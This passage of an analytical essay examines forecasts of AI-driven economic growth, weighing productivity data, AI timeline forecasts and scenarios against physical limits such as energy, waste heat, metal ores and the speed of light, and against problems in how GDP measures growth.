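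World growth has hardly changed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) expects 3.2 percent in 2026 and 3.3 percent in each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). At 3.2 percent, the world economy doubles in 22 years. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is slightly less optimistic about 2026. It expects growth to slow from 3.5 percent in 2025 to 3.1 percent, as Hou (2026) reported in Yicai's *IMF: Global growth lowered to 3.1%*. (These rates are higher than the World Bank's 2.7 percent mainly because the OECD and IMF give more weight to poorer countries, which tend to grow faster.)

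Output per hour of work is a better test of whether the first transition has begun, since automation should let people produce more in less time. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour outside farming rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026), then raised the estimate to 2.4 percent (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since 1947, so the past year was about average.

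In the third quarter, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020. Workers received 52.7 percent of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Automation would raise the first figure and lower the second, but so could other things. An industrial explosion would have to show up in manufacturing, and so far it hasn't. Manufacturing output per hour fell 0.1 percent over the year, and since late 2019 it has risen only 0.3 percent a year, compared with an average of 2 percent since 1987.

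AI is already adding to growth, but mainly because companies are spending heavily on data centres and chips. Any large building boom would have this effect. The IMF describes the technology boom as a rise in demand and says it remains to be seen whether higher productivity will follow. According to Xinhua, the OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth if people used it more widely and intensively. Fewer than 10 percent of people use it at work every day, and most firms that have adopted it haven't reorganized around it. Even the full 0.6 points would shorten the time the world economy takes to double from 22 years to between 18 and 19.

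AI research itself has sped up much more. METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80 percent of the speedup is due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

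So far, the contrast with manufacturing is some evidence for Davidson and Hadshar's order of explosions over Hanson's. A speedup in AI research wouldn't show up in national statistics yet, because very few people work in the field and its results take time to reach other industries.

### Dates for AI and dates for growth

Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In November 2026 they all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

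They reached these dates by extending several trends, including how many research tasks Anthropic has automated and how much time its AI saves. Most of the results fall between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. But METR's estimate, which concerns a single company, influenced them most. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model implied less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. They haven't worked out why the model was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about its new dates too.

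A much larger panel gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). The panel considered AI that could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

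Part of the difference comes from the questions. Experts may take years to agree that something has happened, and AI could become able to do a job long before it was cheap enough. But the panel also seems to have underestimated recent progress. It predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours, with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed, METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

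Both groups estimated when AI would gain certain abilities, but neither forecast how fast the economy would grow afterwards. The panel came closest when it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 24 percent chance that AI would matter about as much as agriculture, and an 11 percent chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. Those events began two of Hanson's growth modes. However, the scale measures importance to society, and AI could be that important without making the economy double every month.

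The gap between the transitions depends less on the dates than on how much of a head start automated researchers get over robots. If AI arrives twenty years later, both transitions will probably come later too. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027 and people take until about 2035 to build a billion humanoids, the head start would be eight years. But AI that capable would probably also speed up the robot factories, so the head start might be much shorter.

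In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI forecast economic growth of 10 percent a year by 2035, and joked that economists would think this insanely high and AI researchers insanely low. They didn't extend the forecast to 2040 because by then, they said, it "goes bananas". At 10 percent a year, the economy doubles in a little over seven years, so it would still be some way from the first transition.

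Growth is much faster in another scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". The US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and countries limit growth to one doubling a year by capping the computing power each may use and letting them trade their allowances. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an online summary, output is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032 or 2033, enough to double in less than 14 months, and only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

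A limit like this would leave the timing of a second transition partly up to governments. At one doubling a year, Hanson's 8 to 16 doublings would take until at least the mid-2040s, counting from when most Americans have stopped working. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives several years before that, so growth might jump in 2040 if governments lifted the limit then. If they kept it, the economy could have the technology for a second transition and still double only once a year. The limit would have to hold in every country with enough computing power and robots to grow on its own, since even a small one that doubled every month could outgrow all the others combined within a year.

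## How many doublings physical limits allow

Even if no government capped growth, the size of the Earth would limit an automated economy. Each doubling takes about as much new energy and material as all the earlier ones combined, so an economy that uses only a small share of the Earth's resources can reach the limit a few doublings later. Under Hanson's rule, the second transition would come 8 to 16 doublings after the first, and the Earth may not have enough resources for that many.

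### Energy

The world used a little over 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of about 19 trillion watts, or terawatts (TW). Energy Education's *Earth's energy flow* puts the sunlight reaching the Earth at 174,000 TW, about 9,000 times as much. If each unit of output always took the same amount of energy, the economy could double about 13 times before it needed all that sunlight.

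Nobody could collect all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Clouds, ice and other bright surfaces reflect about 30 percent of it, and solar panels convert only part of what they absorb into electricity. The blog Do the Math estimates that panels with 20 percent efficiency on every square metre of land would produce about 7,000 TW. Binder's thin-film design would produce about 6,000 TW.

| Energy supply | Power | Multiple of today's use | Doublings from today |
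|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 6,000 to 7,000 TW | 320 to 370 | a little over 8 |
| All sunlight the Earth absorbs | about 122,000 TW | 6,400 | 12 to 13 |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 174,000 TW | 9,200 | 13 |
| The Sun's entire output | 380 trillion TW | 20 trillion | 44 |

Do the Math calculates that growth of 2.3 percent a year would require solar panels on all the land after 275 years. An economy that doubled every month would reach that point in less than nine months.

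The first transition would also use up some of these doublings. In Hanson's illustration of a gradual transition, output doubles nearly five times before growth reaches its final rate. If the first transition used two to five doublings, covering all land with solar panels would allow only three to six more. Reaching even Hanson's minimum of eight would then require covering much of the ocean with panels, leaving the Earth, or getting more output from each unit of energy.

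According to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*, the world economy has grown fourteenfold since the early 1950s, while its energy use has grown only sixfold. If that relationship held, eight doublings of energy use would support about twelve doublings of output. But an automated economy would make mostly metal, machinery and buildings, where energy savings are harder to find. Binder notes in *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and that decades of engineering have hardly narrowed the gap. Output per unit of energy can therefore double at most once more for those metals. Replacing fuel with electricity might add another doubling across the economy, because engines and power stations waste much of the energy in fuel.

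### Waste heat

Heat limits how much energy people can use on Earth, even if the energy comes from nuclear fission or fusion, which don't need sunlight. Almost all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. If people release more heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra amount.

A body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature, which allows a rough estimate of the warming. If today's energy use doubled six times and all of it were nuclear, the extra heat would equal about 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and would warm the surface by about 0.7°C. Nine doublings would warm it by nearly 6°C, and twelve by nearly 40°C. The actual warming would probably be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat.

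Solar power on the ground adds much less heat, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. A panel adds heat only by being darker than the surface it covers, which could matter if panels covered bright deserts. Power beamed down from satellites would add heat just as nuclear power does.

Fusion would give an Earth-bound economy little extra room to grow, at least while people still had to live here, because it would make the planet dangerously hot after about nine doublings. That is roughly when a solar economy would run out of land. Temperature would also be a poor warning if the economy doubled monthly, because the oceans take years to warm and the economy would go from six doublings to twelve in half a year.

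### Metals and land

Binder doesn't think a shortage of minerals would stop an industrial explosion. He points out that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so it could become several times more expensive without slowing the economy much. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, he estimates how much harder mining would become if the economy grew to ten times its present size.

Copper is the most worrying of the major metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would take about as much copper as has ever been mined. The average ore was about 2 percent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 percent today. In an economy ten times larger, miners would be digging ore with about 0.15 percent copper and would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of metal. Below about 0.1 percent, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock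 instead of forming separate mineral grains, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust, and neither aluminium nor iron has a threshold like copper's. Binder concludes that costlier metals would make growth only 2 or 3 percent slower.

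But a tenfold increase is little more than three doublings, and Hanson's minimum is eight. If mines worked 256 times as fast as today, which is eight doublings, the 800 billion tonnes of iron ore in Binder's figures would last about 15 months. Bauxite, the usual ore of aluminium, would last less than eight months. After that, industry would have to use clay and common rock, and Binder doesn't estimate what that would cost at such a scale.

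Rarer elements would run short sooner. Binder's solar design would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 TW, and of tin before 1,000 TW. Seawater contains more iodine, and Binder thinks engineers could design panels without caesium. A commenter on the first part of the series estimated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Gold matters for electronics, so engineers would have to find ways to use much less of it.

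Some critics of the industrial explosion object that cheap labour would make land and ore expensive. In most farming societies workers were plentiful and land was scarce, so much of the income went to landowners. The same could happen if robots did the work.

High prices alone wouldn't stop growth, however. Rent transfers income to landowners, who can invest it, and uses up no steel. Growth slows when producing a tonne of metal from poorer ground takes more machinery and energy. Binder's figures suggest that this would be a small problem for the first three doublings. By the eighth, when solar panels would be competing for nearly all the land, the critics' argument would be much stronger.

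### Limits on speed

Energy supply, waste heat and ore limit how large the economy can become. Other factors limit how fast it can grow at any size. A second transition would require the economy to still be below both kinds of limit.

One such limit comes from Binder's solar power systems, which could double no faster than every 9 to 23 days. He also calculates how far the energy and time needed could fall in principle. The table applies to his fastest design, which has no batteries and powers machines next to the panels. The table also assumes that energy is the only limiting input.

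| Assumptions | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Today's energy cost for materials, with factories and delays included | 9 days |
| Factories take no energy to build | 2.3 days |
| Materials also take only the thermodynamic minimum of energy | 22 hours |
| Processing and installation also take no time | 7 hours |

If the economy was doubling monthly before the second transition, Hanson's extrapolation gives a doubling time of 3 to 12 hours after it. Only the last row of the table shows a doubling time that short, and its assumptions are impossible in practice. Even a perfect solar panel installed at sunset would generate no power until morning.

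The laws of thermodynamics don't rule out doubling in hours. By Binder's figures, the two light-absorbing layers of a solar panel would repay the energy needed to make them in about two hours of average sunlight. Nearly all the rest of the energy used to make a panel goes into protecting and supporting those layers and carrying the current away. A much thinner panel might therefore allow faster doubling, if it could survive outdoors and the factories could keep up. Switching energy sources wouldn't obviously help, since Binder finds that fossil fuels and nuclear power also have payback times of days to weeks at their physical limits.

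This creates a problem for Hanson's timing. If the first transition leads to monthly doubling, Hanson's 8 to 16 doublings would take about a year, but a doubling time of nine days would be only about three times faster. Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days with nanotechnology, but even that would be at most about ten times faster than monthly doubling. If automation leads to yearly doubling, growth could still speed up fortyfold or more, but by Hanson's count the second transition would come 8 to 16 years later.

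Davidson and Hadshar's learning curves give a more optimistic estimate, in which doubling times could fall below a day before the Earth ran out of room for robots. But reaching that speed would take a billionfold increase in the number of humanoids, to about 100 trillion. Binder assumes that a working robot uses about a kilowatt, so 100 trillion would need 100,000 TW. That is about four-fifths of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, leaving only about a fifth for everything else, including the factories that make the robots.

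Solar panels on all land would supply 6,000 TW, enough to run at most 6 trillion such robots. An automated economy that started with a billion robots could therefore multiply their number by at most 6,000. If that economy doubled yearly at first and costs halved every three doublings, the doubling time would fall to about 20 days by the time the robots used all the power. If costs halved with every doubling, the doubling time could fall below a day, but the economy would probably reach Binder's speed limit first.

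### Growth beyond Earth

Moving industry into space would relax several of these limits. Panels in orbit around the Sun could avoid night and clouds, and each square metre would receive nearly seven times the average sunlight of a good site on the ground. Escaping the Earth's gravity takes about 63 megajoules per kilogram, less than the 76 that Binder gives for making a kilogram of aluminium, although real rockets use much more. Using the Sun's full output would allow about 31 more doublings than using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

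Distance would be a serious obstacle to expanding into space in the first year or two. The Moon is about three days away, but a trip to Mars on a fuel-saving route takes seven months or more. An economy that doubled every month would grow more than a hundredfold during that trip. A 1,000-tonne factory that also doubled monthly would then need 20 months to become a billion tonnes of industry. For space to provide room for a second transition on Hanson's schedule, companies would have to start building there before the first transition ended, or send up far larger factories.

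Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that growth of 2 percent a year, close to today's rate, would make the economy about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times larger in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. By the same reasoning, he says, the economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20 years.

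Karnofsky's maximums are generous because they count atoms that nobody could reach in the time available. If the economy doubled monthly and energy use per unit of output stayed constant, it would need all of the Sun's power in less than four years. Nothing could reach another star by then, since the nearest is more than four light years away.

After that, the speed of light would limit growth. Suppose ships leave in every direction at nearly that speed. After t years they have reached everything within about t light years, so

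volume reached = (4/3) × π × t³

If ships spread outward at a constant speed and stars are spread evenly, the available resources grow with the cube of the time since the ships left. Whenever that time doubles, resources increase eightfold, or three doublings. Every three doublings therefore take twice as long as the previous three, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. The annual growth rate is 3/t, where t is the number of years since departure. After a century, resources are growing by about 3 percent a year, close to the world economy's growth today, and after a thousand years by 0.3 percent. Eventually the ships would leave the thin disc that contains most of the galaxy's stars, and growth would slow further.

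A single new colony could still double every month for a while, but all the colonies together couldn't sustain that rate. A second transition would therefore have to happen inside the solar system, and probably early, while plenty of sunlight and material was still unused.

### Value without more matter

Some of Karnofsky's readers objected that people could keep making life better without using more material. He replies in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* by imagining a year in which every second is worth as much as the world's current annual output. Even if every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, 2 percent annual growth would reach that total in a little over 9,000 years. He accepts that value could in theory keep rising after that, but sees no good reason to expect it.

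This argument is much weaker against a second transition, which needs only 8 to 16 more doublings. An economy of ems would produce mostly thought, and computing could become far more efficient. Today's chips use many thousands of times the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit at room temperature. If engineers closed part of that gap, the same power station could power a thousand times as much thinking, which is about ten doublings.

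Better software could also spread in minutes, so the amount of useful thought might briefly double in hours, even though the number of solar panels couldn't. But new chips would still have to come from factories, and each software improvement would raise output only once. More thought would also add less and less value if people wanted houses or spacecraft. Computing alone could therefore make an economy much more valuable, but the economy could keep doubling in hours only if large improvements kept coming indefinitely.

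### What GDP would measure

Economists usually measure growth by real GDP, the value of everything an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. Philip Trammell told Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity". Statisticians can't add cars to haircuts, so they weight the growth of each product by its share of spending, and those shares change.

Suppose machine-made goods double every year while services that people insist on getting from other people grow 1 percent. If machine-made goods account for 80 percent of spending, measured growth is about 80 percent a year. If they become so cheap that they account for only 10 percent, measured growth falls to about 11 percent, even though their output still doubles every year. The essay by Epoch AI notes that real GDP growth could fall despite full automation and explosive growth in every ordinary sense, and this is one way that could happen.

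New products are another problem, because statisticians measure inflation by comparing the price of the same thing at two dates and so usually miss what people gain when something first becomes available. DeLong tried to correct for this with his extra factor of four since 1800. After full automation, most products might be less than a year old, and any such correction could be larger than the growth it adjusts.

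Binder avoids GDP for this reason and measures physical output, which he considers a better guide to military power and material abundance. Energy use or the number of machines would also be easier to compare across a transition in which nearly all prices changed. But physical measures can miss large gains in productivity. If a new way of computing made every em a hundred times more productive, the economy could change enormously while its power stations and factories kept doubling at the same rate.
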